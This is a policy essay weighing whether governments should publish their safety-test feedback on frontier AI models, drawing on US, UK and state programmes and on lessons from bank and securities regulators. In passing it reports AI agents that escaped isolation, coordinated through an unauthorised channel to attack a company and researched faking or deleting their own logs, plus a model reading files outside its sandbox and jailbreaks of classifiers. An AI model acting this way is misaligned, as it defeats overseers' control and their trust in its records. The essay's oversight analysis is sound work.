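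According to The Straits Times, Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents with their models. SB 53 allows California to accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict. A developer that used this option might report to the federal government instead, and its incidents could then be missing from California's annual totals.

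New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's approach under amendments she and the legislature agreed on. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and issue annual reports. The state's Freedom of Information Law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and information that would endanger lives or computer security, which could cover much of what developers submit.

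Both laws should make it easier to compare what developers promise with what they do, but they do less to inform the public about government feedback. SB 53 doesn't give any California agency the job of testing models, so the state won't have much feedback of its own to publish unless officials start responding to the incident reports in detail.

### What developers say about government tests

The fullest public accounts of what government testers found, and how companies responded, are still the two posts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on 12 September 2025. The companies wrote about the flaws, several of which the first section described, only after fixing them.

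The posts also describe a range of repairs. OpenAI changed its product in response to some of UK AISI's reports, changed how it enforced its policies in response to others, and retrained parts of its classifiers. Anthropic improved its systems' ability to recognise requests that users had disguised with codes or broken into harmless-looking pieces. These descriptions show that the feedback mattered without telling attackers how to carry out an attack.

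But neither the two companies nor the agencies published the testers' reports. In its coverage of the work, CyberScoop cited OpenAI for the details of what the British testers had received. Readers can't find out whether the testers raised other problems that remain unsolved, and they can learn whether the testers thought a fix was adequate only where the company chose to pass on their opinion.

Anthropic wrote that the two institutes had also commented on its standards of evidence, its monitoring after release and its ability to respond quickly, and had helped identify where its account of the threats might need more support, but it gave no examples. This omission is harder to justify on security grounds, because advice that a company needs better evidence for a claim would rarely help anyone attack its models. Such advice could also matter a lot to a customer relying on that claim.

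Developers disclose more regularly through system cards, which they publish with major models. The table lists the 2025 posts alongside some more recent company documents.

| Company document | Who tested | What they found or examined, and what changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's post, September 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI | Flaws in ChatGPT Agent and in biological safeguards, which led to product fixes, changes in enforcement and retrained classifiers |
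| Anthropic's post, September 2025 | CAISI and UK AISI | Ways past its classifiers, which led to patches and a redesigned safeguard |
| Google's announcement of Gemini 3, November 2025 | UK AISI, among others | Google reported giving early access, without findings or resulting changes |
| Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | An outside partner | The model used a flaw to read files outside its test environment, and Anthropic rated the incident as low severity |
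| OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Alignment tests by both, and UK AISI's tests of how well overseers can monitor the model |
| Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | METR, a non-profit | A report on the model's capabilities |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets UK AISI's work apart most clearly, with two sections under its name. These sections are short. The monitoring chapter runs from page 43 to page 70, and UK AISI's section fills less than a page at the end. That may be reasonable, since OpenAI ran many more tests. Still, the developer decides how much space the government's findings get, and a short section leaves UK AISI little room to explain a disagreement. UK AISI published a separate post on Astra's supply-chain attacks, which it called a new evaluation, 25 days after the card came out.

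Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is vaguer about the incident in the table. It attributes the observation to "a partner", so readers can't tell from that passage whether a government found the problem. This ambiguity matters more than usual for this model because American organisations reportedly had early access and UK AISI didn't.

The next version's card includes a report by METR, which is listed in the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card. Independent testers like METR can tell the public some of what governments don't, but they can't fully replace agencies with access to classified intelligence about how a hostile state might use a model.

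Even a clear finding can be hard to apply to the product someone uses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A government test of Mythos could therefore produce an alarming score that is accurate for the underlying model but misleading about Fable. To be useful, a card would have to identify the version officials tested and which safeguards were on.

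Developers can also revise what they have published. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, has a public change log. If a government tester finds a flaw after release, the company could record the finding and the repair in a log like this once it is safe to publish them.

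## The case for publication

People across American politics want the government to publish more of its feedback to AI developers. On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations wrote to President Trump asking him to publish the voluntary framework. They included Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that usually wants less regulation, and Public Citizen, a consumer group that usually wants more. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology.

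The signatories would probably use the framework for opposite purposes. ARI wants federal safety standards for AI developers and independent checks on whether they meet them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also signed. Its senior fellow Adam Thierer told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", more arbitrary and burdensome than what the Biden administration had offered. If the White House published the text, ARI could check whether the rules were strict enough and Thierer could question the need for them.

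Others want different documents. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sued four federal agencies in September for the framework's text, the participants' names and the legal basis. Senator Budd asked for CAISI's research. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that both the criteria and the results are secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, called the White House's decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules", according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, is more concerned about who conducts the reviews. She co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of advanced AI under civilian leadership, and says it "belongs in a civilian agency,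 where it can be seen and questioned", according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

| Who | Background | What they want the public to see | What they would keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect Democracy | Non-profit | The framework's text, participants, access criteria and legal basis | Classified benchmarks and thresholds |
| ARI and its co-signers | Left and right | The framework's standards, requirements, structure and operation | Parts that confidentiality or national security requires |
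| Cato Institute | Libertarian | Definitions, criteria and results | Details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack |
| Adam Thierer | Free-market | The review process, though he objects to licensing in any case | No limit stated |
| Chris McGuire | Foreign policy | The rules, which he also seems to think shouldn't be voluntary | No limit stated |
| Lori Trahan | Democrat | The work of a civilian agency | No limit stated |
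| Ted Budd | Republican | CAISI's research | Whatever it isn't possible to publish |

None of them has called for publishing the full exchanges between officials and developers. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) expressly leaves out internal deliberations.

### Companies need to know the rules

The framework can affect when a company releases a product and which customers get it first. The argument for publication is that everyone in a market should be able to read a rule that affects it this much, including companies that officials didn't invite to the briefing.

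Smaller developers feel this most. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source labs fear the framework will steer customers towards closed models that look "government-approved". Companies working with open-weight models didn't know whether they could submit one for review or what would happen if they did. Semafor reported a related worry in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might decline to take part because they knew too little about the framework, which would be a poor result for a voluntary scheme. But Forlini's sources said that some smaller companies attended, so the division isn't simply between large and small.

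Investors make a similar complaint. Chavez (2026), in *Declaration of Tom Chavez*, a sworn statement for Protect Democracy's lawsuit, recalls running data companies when Europe and the United States were introducing strict privacy laws. He could read those laws and design a business to comply with them, and he co-founded companies that existed because of published rules. Griff Bohm, whose firm invests in companies that test and verify AI systems, told the court that investors can price a burdensome regime if they know what it is. Bohm supports review before release, but he said that a company building a testing product to a guessed specification would lose a product cycle when the real one came out.

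These are witnesses for one side, and they mostly describe uncertainty and give no figures for lost investment. Chavez also said his firm was about to finance two new AI companies, so the secrecy hadn't stopped him from investing.

Arthur Rothrock's company, Legion, had a more definite loss. It was using Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop software for lawyers when the Commerce Department's June order led Anthropic to switch the model off for everyone, and it lost access for 18 days. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), Rothrock describes having to consider moving engineers from product work to backup systems in case Legion lost access again. He also didn't know whether future restrictions would depend on nationality, which matters because his other software developers are in Canada.

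Publishing the framework might not help Rothrock much. The shutdown order came seven weeks before the White House finished the framework, and it rested on export-control law. To judge the risk of another shutdown, he would need to know why officials issued the order and why they withdrew it.

State legislators have a stronger claim to see the text. In August, California's legislature was considering SB 813, a bill to set up a commission that would designate independent bodies to verify AI systems for developers who chose to seek certification. Becker explains in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (2026) that legislators couldn't decide whether to copy, complement or depart from federal rules they weren't allowed to read. They had written their own voluntary scheme in public, and when consumer groups objected to a provision on liability, they removed it and the groups dropped their opposition.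 Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) similarly argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that courts can't review decisions they can't identify.

This argument supports publishing general rules, decisions about which models they apply to, and the grounds on which officials may ask a company to delay or restrict a release, but it gives no reason to publish a model's test scores.

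The Commerce Department's June order, which gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, makes refusing to take part in the voluntary framework look risky. That weakens an argument the administration could make against publication, that nobody needs to read a voluntary framework to obey the law.

A harder problem is that companies can exploit a clear threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wants developers to be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether officials will review it. She points out that the government has long published technical limits in its export-control rules, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. But she warns that a developer could easily get round a limit on training compute by staying just under it, or by using later training to add dangerous abilities without crossing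 it. She therefore wants officials to use any threshold as a first screen, followed by further tests, and to have the authority to update the criteria. This would make the rule harder to exploit, but developers would be less able to predict whether officials will review their models.

### Buyers and states need the findings

Officials with early access to a model can learn things that customers can't, and the developer has an interest in describing its product favourably. If the officials' findings would change what customers buy or how they use the model, keeping the findings secret leaves customers exposed to risks the government knows about.

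*Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes Merve Hickok, who wrote that participating companies would presumably learn how their models scored "while the public will be kept in the dark". She added that security staff at critical infrastructure companies might not know either, nor might a model's own developers if they lacked security clearance. Cato adds that when something goes wrong, a business that knew the official test findings could better judge whether the fault lay in the model or in the business's setup of it.

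Budd's example of DeepSeek suggests that businesses use this kind of information, at least when the product is Chinese. States could also use it to decide which risks their own laws need to cover, though Becker asked only for the rules.

The case for publication covers test results, and recommended fixes once the developer has repaired the fault. How much the results would help buyers depends on what officials test. CAISI concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and much of the harm from those would fall on people who never bought the model. A hospital would benefit more from knowing how easily an outsider could hijack an agent that reads patients' records than from knowing that a chatbot could help someone attack a company network.

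De Mooy's proposed minimum wouldn't meet this need. She asks for yearly statistics on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided, plus prompt notice and a stated reason when a review leads to a restriction. This information would help the public judge the review programme, but a buyer would learn almost nothing from it about a model that passed.

### Outside experts can find mistakes

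Official testers can be wrong. CAISI, for example, at first misjudged how serious the flaws in ChatGPT Agent were. It caught that mistake itself, but it might not catch the next one. Cato complains that nobody outside the framework knows who the evaluators are, whether they are competent or whether their assumptions are sound, so independent scholars can't check the work.

Protect Democracy's main evidence that outside checking works is the response to the Hugging Face break-in. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on how its agents had broken in. The same day, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an analysis of about 1,300 records of the agents' actions. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from each other, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some had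 also researched how to fake or delete the records of their own behaviour.

Researchers working on this kind of failure can't tell whether government reviewers test for it. They may repeat work that officials have already done, or assume that officials are testing for a danger when nobody is.

But OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to investigate, so they weren't working from public documents. The episode therefore supports giving qualified outsiders access at least as much as it supports publishing everything. A score alone would have been little use to them, because checking a result requires the method, the test records and often the model itself. The argument covers both general criteria and test results, and it justifies more detail about each than a buyer would need.

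Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023, proposes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that CAISI publish a "public tier" of evaluations alongside the classified ones. He answers the objection that this would show adversaries what to evade by pointing out that the algorithms protecting federal computer systems are public, and that NIST developed its standards for resisting quantum computers in the open. The comparison is only partly convincing, because people can study an encryption algorithm without learning the secret key, but a developer that has a test's questions can train a model to answer them.

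### A secret review can look like approval

If a company announces that its model has completed a government security review, many customers will assume that officials found it safe. They can't check that assumption if the criteria and the result are both secret. De Mooy thinks the government could offer companies this kind of announcement as an incentive to take part. According to Semafor, administration officials told companies at the same meeting that they wouldn't publish the framework and that they would hold a public event to promote it later in August.

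Cato asks whether a developer would remain liable for damage if it made a false claim about safety and the government still approved the model. A secret review makes that harder to settle, because an injured customer couldn't tell whether officials had examined the claim.

In Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, ARI's president, Brad Carson, draws a comparison with banking. He said a bank's outside auditors need to understand what counts as a violation, and savers need to know their bank must meet strong standards. The comparison supports publishing the rules more than publishing the findings, since American bank examiners' reports are mostly confidential.

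Neither De Mooy nor Cato cites a developer that has passed off a review as an endorsement, so this risk is still a prediction. Publication could make the problem worse, because a company with a good official score would surely advertise it. UK AISI deals with the risk partly by stating that it takes no responsibility for a developer's decision to release a model.

The argument mainly concerns decisions about coverage, test results and the outcome of any request to delay a release. A short notice would address most of it if it stated which version officials tested, which risks they tested for and any remaining concerns. A ban on claiming government approval might work nearly as well and would reveal even less.

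### Published results give everyone a common measure

Budd argued that open findings help later researchers and the organisations that design AI tests. When CAISI tests many models the same way and publishes its methods and results, other testers can compare their results with CAISI's and investigate the differences. Without a common reference, each developer can choose the test that makes its model look best.

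Taylor wants federal agencies to use such a measure when they buy AI. NIST has validated encryption products against a public standard, FIPS 140, since 1995, and he credits that programme with creating a market for trustworthy encryption products. He wants agencies to ask AI suppliers which limits on a system's behaviour have been checked, how, and with how much uncertainty. Companies like those Bohm invests in could then sell those checks.

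Taylor prefers this to a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body funded by the leading developers and modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. He objects that such a body would put measurement inside the institutions being measured.

A common measure requires publishing general criteria and test results, but not reports of unrepaired flaws or private messages. The results must cover most of the important models, and CAISI doesn't publish those now. Once large contracts depend on a score, developers will also have a strong reason to train for the test. Taylor would start with biodefence, child safety and ways of identifying AI-generated material, because groups that worked with NIST are already active in those fields. That seems practical, but it leaves for later cyberattacks, the danger that prompted the classified benchmarks and much of the pressure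 for secrecy.

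## The case for confidentiality

Governments have good reasons to keep some of their feedback private. A report on an unrepaired flaw can help an attacker, and a developer that submits models voluntarily can stop doing so if officials publish every fault they find. These are strong grounds for withholding findings and technical details, but much weaker grounds for withholding general rules. Many of these reasons also expire, because a flaw is less dangerous to describe once the developer has fixed it.

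### What officials have said

American officials have rarely explained their secrecy in public. In August a White House official said only that the government wouldn't broadcast everything unclassified. Axios noted that the executive order doesn't require officials to publish the framework, though this doesn't explain why they should keep it private. Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still evolving, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

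ONCD gave more formal reasons on 30 October, when it responded for itself and three other agencies to Protect Democracy's request for records. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, it refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite a September agreement with the group. One was the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) quotes ONCD's letter, which warned of "grave damage to national security". The letter doesn't describe what the framework requires, so outsiders can't tell which part would cause the damage.

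Sean Cairncross, who heads ONCD, has come closer to giving a rationale in his speeches. At a security conference he said that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", and that handling AI responsibly meant keeping it from adversaries. CyberScoop's *Governments 'buying time' in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says* adds that US agencies had that week accused Chinese companies of illegally trying to distil American models, which means training their own models on the American ones' outputs. Cairncross was talking about the technology, and publishing a test report doesn't give anyone a model. But his argument could easily extend to withholding findings that would help an attacker until defenders are ready, which would require secrecy for a limited time.

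In the table, "inferred" means that officials don't seem to have given the reason publicly, though it follows from how testing works.

| Reason | Who has given it | Feedback it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings could help attackers | Anonymous sources, about CAISI's reports, and ONCD in general terms | Detailed test results and methods | Until defences catch up, or indefinitely for some biological details |
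| Users are at risk until a fix arrives | The British government and developers, mostly through their practice | Recommended fixes | Until the fix reaches users |
| Early results may mislead | Inferred | Test results on unfinished models | Until release or the end of testing |
| Feedback contains trade secrets | ONCD, about lists of trusted partners | Technical details and customer names | While the secret has commercial value |
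| Findings could move markets | Inferred | Test results, and requests to delay a release | Until everyone can see them at once |
| Developers might stop cooperating | Inferred from Cairncross's remarks and the order's terms | Test results, recommended fixes and exchanges | While testing is voluntary |
| Officials would write less frankly | ONCD, as a legal ground | Drafts and internal messages | Possibly many years |

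### Findings that could help an attacker

The more detailed a finding is, the more it can help an attacker. An attacker might use a score to choose which model to try, but could use a working jailbreak immediately.

The anonymous sources who described the halt in CAISI's reports linked it to fears that models such as Mythos could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The published accounts don't explain how a CAISI report would add to that danger. Gizmodo noted that Anthropic released a public version of Mythos, with additional guardrails, in the same week. Attackers could then learn a good deal about the model by using it, so an official score would have helped them little, and much less than a tested method of bypassing the guardrails.

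The danger also depends on whether anyone can repair the model. A developer can update a closed model for all its users, but it can't recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. A jailbreak for one of those copies could keep working indefinitely. CAISI still writes about open-weight models, where this risk is greatest, so the risk is probably not the main reason for its silence about other models. Those reports also show that officials can warn people about weak safeguards without publishing instructions for defeating them.

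The case for permanent secrecy is strongest for biological findings. A software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once people install the patch. Suppose instead that testers record a model's correct answer to a difficult step in making a pathogen. The developer can train the next version to refuse the question, but the recorded answer will be just as dangerous as before. Officials could reasonably keep that record secret for good while telling the public that the model had given meaningful help. They could also reasonably keep test questions secret for good if the questions draw on classified intelligence.

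A columnist at Semafor defends some of the secrecy on different grounds. He thinks the framework is really meant to give the US government a head start on what is coming, which could be valuable for cyber offence and defence and is "something you'd want to keep private anyway". That would justify secrecy for as long as the advantage lasted, but it is hard to reconcile with giving developers honest feedback, since an agency that hopes to exploit a weakness has a motive not to mention it. The columnist also concedes that secrecy about the whole process doesn't inspire confidence, and notes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars that way.

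Officials can sometimes disclose a general concern while keeping the dangerous details confidential. In June, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter said officials were worried about what users could get the models to do with their prompts. The government could have confirmed that itself without releasing any dangerous prompts.

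### Flaws the developer hasn't fixed

Publishing a flaw before the developer fixes it endangers people who may not know they are using the product. OpenAI needed one business day to fix the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Announcing them during that day would have helped attackers more than customers, whose only real defence was to stop using the agent.

Security researchers' standard answer to this problem is coordinated disclosure. They tell the company privately, give it time to fix the flaw, and then publish. Nick Andersen, the acting head of CISA, seems to have something similar in mind for Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. In CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026), he praises it as a way to handle "vulnerability reporting and disclosure at scale", though it is unclear from the remark who would receive the disclosures.

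Some repairs take much longer than a day. Anthropic had to redesign its safeguard to address the jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, and some weaknesses may never have a complete fix. Keeping every finding secret until it is fixed could therefore keep some secret forever, and would give developers a reason to work slowly. So the argument justifies a delay that officials can extend if they state a reason, and, for weaknesses that are especially hard to fix, a public warning that leaves out the method.

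### Results about an unfinished model

A test result describes one version of a model with a particular set of safeguards. If the developer then retrains the model or adds a classifier, the result may no longer apply to anything a customer can buy. An early result can also be too reassuring. If CAISI had published its first view of the ChatGPT Agent flaws, it would have told the public that attackers couldn't exploit them.

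This is a good reason to wait, but it matters less because the framework favors nearly finished models. A finding about such a model will often still hold on release day. When it doesn't, officials can say which version they tested and what has changed since. The joint report on Kimi K3 was labeled preliminary and described the limits of its tests, so readers could take both into account.

Some models never reach customers, so a rule of waiting until release to publish feedback needs an exception. An unreleased OpenAI model took part in the Hugging Face break-in. A company can run such a model internally for months, and it can harm outsiders who never had access to it.

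### Trade secrets and share prices

Testers sometimes see design documents and the inner workings of safeguards, which a competitor could copy. They may also learn who a developer's customers are. Of the 30 records ONCD withheld, 28 were messages telling developers which trusted partners could have early access to a model. According to Bot Mutiny, ONCD justified this by saying the names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes.

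A rival might use those names to approach the customers. A foreign intelligence service could use them to find organisations that hold an unreleased model and are easier to break into than its developer. That is probably one reason ONCD cited national security for these records too. The list should become less useful to intelligence services once the model is on general sale. It may stay useful to rivals for longer, but that doesn't obviously prevent officials from saying how many partners they approved or which industries those partners came from.

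Anthropic, an AI developer, has proposed a narrower form of confidentiality than blanket secrecy. Its proposed transparency rules would require companies to publish summaries of their tests, results and safety measures with each new model. Companies could redact trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the model's security, but they would have to briefly identify and justify each omission. The proposal covers companies' own documents, but officials could apply the same method to a government report, redacting the sensitive parts and publishing the rest.

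Publishing feedback could also disrupt markets. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) says that two leading developers were reportedly preparing public offerings expected to be among the largest in history. A government report of a serious fault could change the price of such an offering by billions of dollars, even if the testers later withdrew the finding. That is a strong reason to check a result before publishing it. But Protect Democracy reasonably cites the offerings to show why the public needs the records quickly. If a confirmed finding would change what investors are willing to pay, keeping it secret means that they pay the wrong price and gives an advantage to anyone who hears about it privately. Officials can avoid both problems by releasing confirmed findings to everyone at the same time.

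### Cooperation and frankness

American and British testers rely on developers that are free to refuse testing. A developer that expects officials to publish every fault might submit its model later, explain less about it or stop submitting models. Publication could also punish companies for cooperating. If officials publish faults only in the models that developers volunteer, a company that refuses testing will have a cleaner public record than one that agrees to it.

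Cairncross hasn't made this argument explicitly, but in a speech reported by CyberScoop he said he wants a "flexible, adaptable structure that enables information sharing between industry and government". President Trump has also proposed an information-sharing group for the AI industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. American law already offers companies a similar bargain over cyber threats. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which ONCD cited in its refusal, protects companies from some lawsuits when they share threat information and keeps that information out of public-records releases. Protect Democracy (2026) said in its September motion that Gold Eagle depended on statutory protections due to expire at the end of that month, while Congress was still debating them. If companies share flaws only because the law protects them, officials have reason to fear that they would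 share less without that protection.

It is hard to say how real the threat of withdrawal is for model testing. Anthropic showed that a developer can withhold a model when it kept Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, but it gave no public explanation, and nothing links the decision to UK AISI's practice of publishing results. In the week before the reported halt, OpenAI called for CAISI to be strengthened, according to Gizmodo. CAISI's recent reports had been about OpenAI's Chinese competitors, so this support may not mean that OpenAI would accept published results about its own models.

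The threat matters less where the law can compel access, as it now can in the European Union, though even there a reluctant company could answer only the exact question officials asked. Under a voluntary scheme, officials could reduce the threat by telling developers in advance what they will publish and when.

Another argument for confidentiality is that it helps officials speak frankly, which would matter even if testing were compulsory. A tester who suspects a serious flaw should tell the developer while the evidence is still thin. If the message could appear in a newspaper as the government's verdict, the tester might delay the warning until there was firmer proof, or give it by telephone, leaving no record for anyone who later investigated an accident. ONCD relied partly on the legal protection for officials' deliberations, and bank supervisors have long defended confidential examinations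 on similar grounds.

An official who knows that a draft will come out next year may still write it cautiously, which is a reason for long secrecy. That reason applies to drafts, internal disagreements and tentative messages, but not to a finished test result or a request that a company delay a release. Such a request is a decision that has already affected someone, even if an official made it informally.

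### Why the rules are harder to keep secret

Most of these arguments barely apply to a document that sets out which models officials review, who reviews them and for how long. Such a document needn't describe any flaw or contain a developer's secrets. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". De Mooy would also keep some technical detail classified, but would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the NSA director's decision-making process.

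The risk that developers will stay just under a published threshold might justify redacting a number or a test, but it doesn't justify withholding the rest of the feedback from everyone outside the briefing.

Cairncross's other theme, that AI moves too fast for fixed rules, is closer to the claim that the framework is still evolving. He told the Black Hat conference in August that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours" after the government finished it. This is an argument against binding regulation, but officials can publish a voluntary document one week and replace it the next. They had told companies that they might extend the framework to open-weight models, a change that companies left out of those discussions would need to know about.

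A better version of the point, though officials haven't put it this way, is that publishing an immature text may force an agency to defend it against critics and lawyers when it ought to be revising it. Semafor's columnist thinks the government has little to hide yet because it is still learning, and compares AI with aviation in the 1920s. That could excuse a short delay, or a text marked as a draft. It is a weaker defence of ONCD's refusal on 30 October, nearly three months after the companies at the August briefing had, according to Nolan, agreed to the arrangement.

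In its letter, ONCD goes further than any of these arguments by saying that the agencies couldn't release even part of the framework. But the executive order had already made some of the arrangement's main terms public, including the 30-day limit and the NSA director's role. Some in the industry told Semafor that secrecy about the rest might put off the companies that weren't at the briefing. If it does, the government may lose some of the cooperation it wants.

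## What other regulators learned by publishing or withholding feedback

Much of the case for confidentiality depends on two claims. One is that officials and companies speak less frankly when they expect the public to read what they say. The other is that private feedback works well enough because companies act on it and describe it honestly. Regulators of banks, medicines and listed companies have changed their publication rules, which has let researchers test both claims. Publicity seems to make officials more guarded, at least in live discussion. But companies seem to respond more to criticism once the regulator publishes it, and drug companies that were free to describe private criticism in their own words left most of it out.

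### Whether publicity makes officials more guarded

The most direct evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, the 19 officials who discuss and set US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members thought only the minutes were kept. In October 1993, when the committee was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had also kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members assumed it would publish future ones too. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

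Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared how members talked in the four years before the discovery and the four years after. They counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and used software to sort the text into topics based on which words tend to appear together. They also separated the part of each meeting where members present views of the economy prepared over several weeks from the part where they debate what to do about interest rates, mostly in response to the chairman's proposal.

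The debate became more scripted. Members made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions, but spoke 30% more words and used 45% more numbers. In the prepared part, they asked about as many questions as before but used 53% more numbers.

A before-and-after comparison can mislead because the economy also changed during those eight years. The Federal Reserve also began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interjections. The study therefore compared newer and more experienced members at the same meetings. Newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publicity should affect them more, and it did. Relative to a colleague with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve, a newcomer asked fewer questions in the debate, by about half the earlier average. Newcomers also became slightly less likely to express disagreement with Greenspan's proposal, though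 this result was not statistically significant in one of the study's checks.

So Greenspan was partly right. But newcomers also brought more data and a wider range of topics to the prepared part of the meeting, and the topics they raised became a better predictor of what their colleagues, including Greenspan, would discuss next. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the harm from lost candour, though they don't claim that interest-rate decisions improved. Their measure is indirect, since people might take up a colleague's topic because it is useful or just because it is safe.

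The five-year delay didn't stop members from becoming guarded, so withholding AI testers' messages for a year or two probably wouldn't keep the testers frank. The Bank of England addressed this problem by publishing only some of the discussion. Its interest-rate committee debates freely on the first day of a meeting and reads prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day with an eight-year delay and keeping the first day private.

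Written feedback also changes when regulators publish it, but in less consistent ways. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reviews each listed company's filings at least once every three years and sends the company its comments in a letter. In 2004 it announced that it would start publishing these letters. In a study summarised for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Duro, Heese and Ormazabal found that the letters then became shorter and covered fewer financial reporting topics. Officials may have dropped concerns they couldn't yet prove, which would be a loss of frankness. They may also have stopped raising trivial points.

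American bank regulators can order a bank to correct serious problems, such as inadequate capital, when gentler methods have failed. A 1989 law made them publish these orders, which they had generally kept secret. Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, found that the orders then became longer and more complex, and used more standard wording. The average order had 46% more words and took another 5.5 years of education to understand, according to Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*, which reports figures from their research. Bank managers may have got less useful advice from orders that officials wrote with newspapers and lawyers in mind.

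*Regulatory Transparency and Regulators' Effort* (2024), a study of SEC reviewers, suggests that publicity could also make regulators more lenient, because a public confrontation is unpleasant for both sides. Bank regulators instead issued more orders and issued them earlier. In counties with more newspapers per person, they were 40% more likely to act than under the old rules, and they acted 31% faster.

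They also paid more attention to problems that outsiders could see. Before the change, a bank with a high share of bad loans (at the 75th percentile) was 1.48 times as likely to receive an order as one with a low share (at the 25th). Afterwards, it was 1.75 times as likely. AI testers who work in public could likewise spend more time on a jailbreak that has been in the news and less on an obscure fault that only they can find.

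The researchers in the bank study had to reconstruct orders that regulators had kept secret, mostly from notices, published after 1989, that ended older orders. Kleymenova and Tomy (2019) acknowledge in *Regulators’ Disclosure Decisions*, an earlier draft, that this method misses secret orders that ended before the law took effect. They limited the problem by going back only four years, and later added some orders from 1983 and 1984 that they found in the National Archives. The law also came during a wave of bank failures, when regulators had other reasons to be strict. Comparing counties helps separate the law's effect from the crisis, since the crisis alone wouldn't obviously make regulators act faster where people read more newspapers.

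### Whether companies act on private feedback

Duro, Heese and Ormazabal compared published SEC letters with earlier private ones, which they obtained through FOIA requests. The letters concerned annual reports from 1998 to 2013. They measured how strongly a company's share price reacted to its earnings announcements in the 360 days before a review began and in the 360 days after. A stronger reaction suggests that investors found the company's figures more informative.

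The reaction was about 10% stronger after a public review, but there was no substantive evidence of a change after a private one. Publicly reviewed companies were also less likely to have to correct their accounts later, and their profits depended less on accounting estimates that managers can adjust. If the private letters had been working well, publishing them should have made much less difference.

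The effect was larger when the letter was more substantive and when institutions that monitor their investments closely owned more of the company's shares. This suggests publication helps mainly when someone has a reason to read the letter and enough influence to make the company respond. For AI, that might be a bank or hospital system negotiating a large contract. An ordinary subscriber is unlikely to read a test report or get a developer to change anything.

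All the private letters came before the policy change and all the public ones after it, so other reforms of the period, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, might explain part of the difference. Anyone could also request the private letters under FOIA, though this took a lot of time, as Boston College's *Greater SEC transparency leads to better enforcement and worthier shareholder suits* notes in describing a related study. So researchers have in effect compared letters that were easy to get with letters that were hard to get, and full secrecy might have made companies even less responsive.

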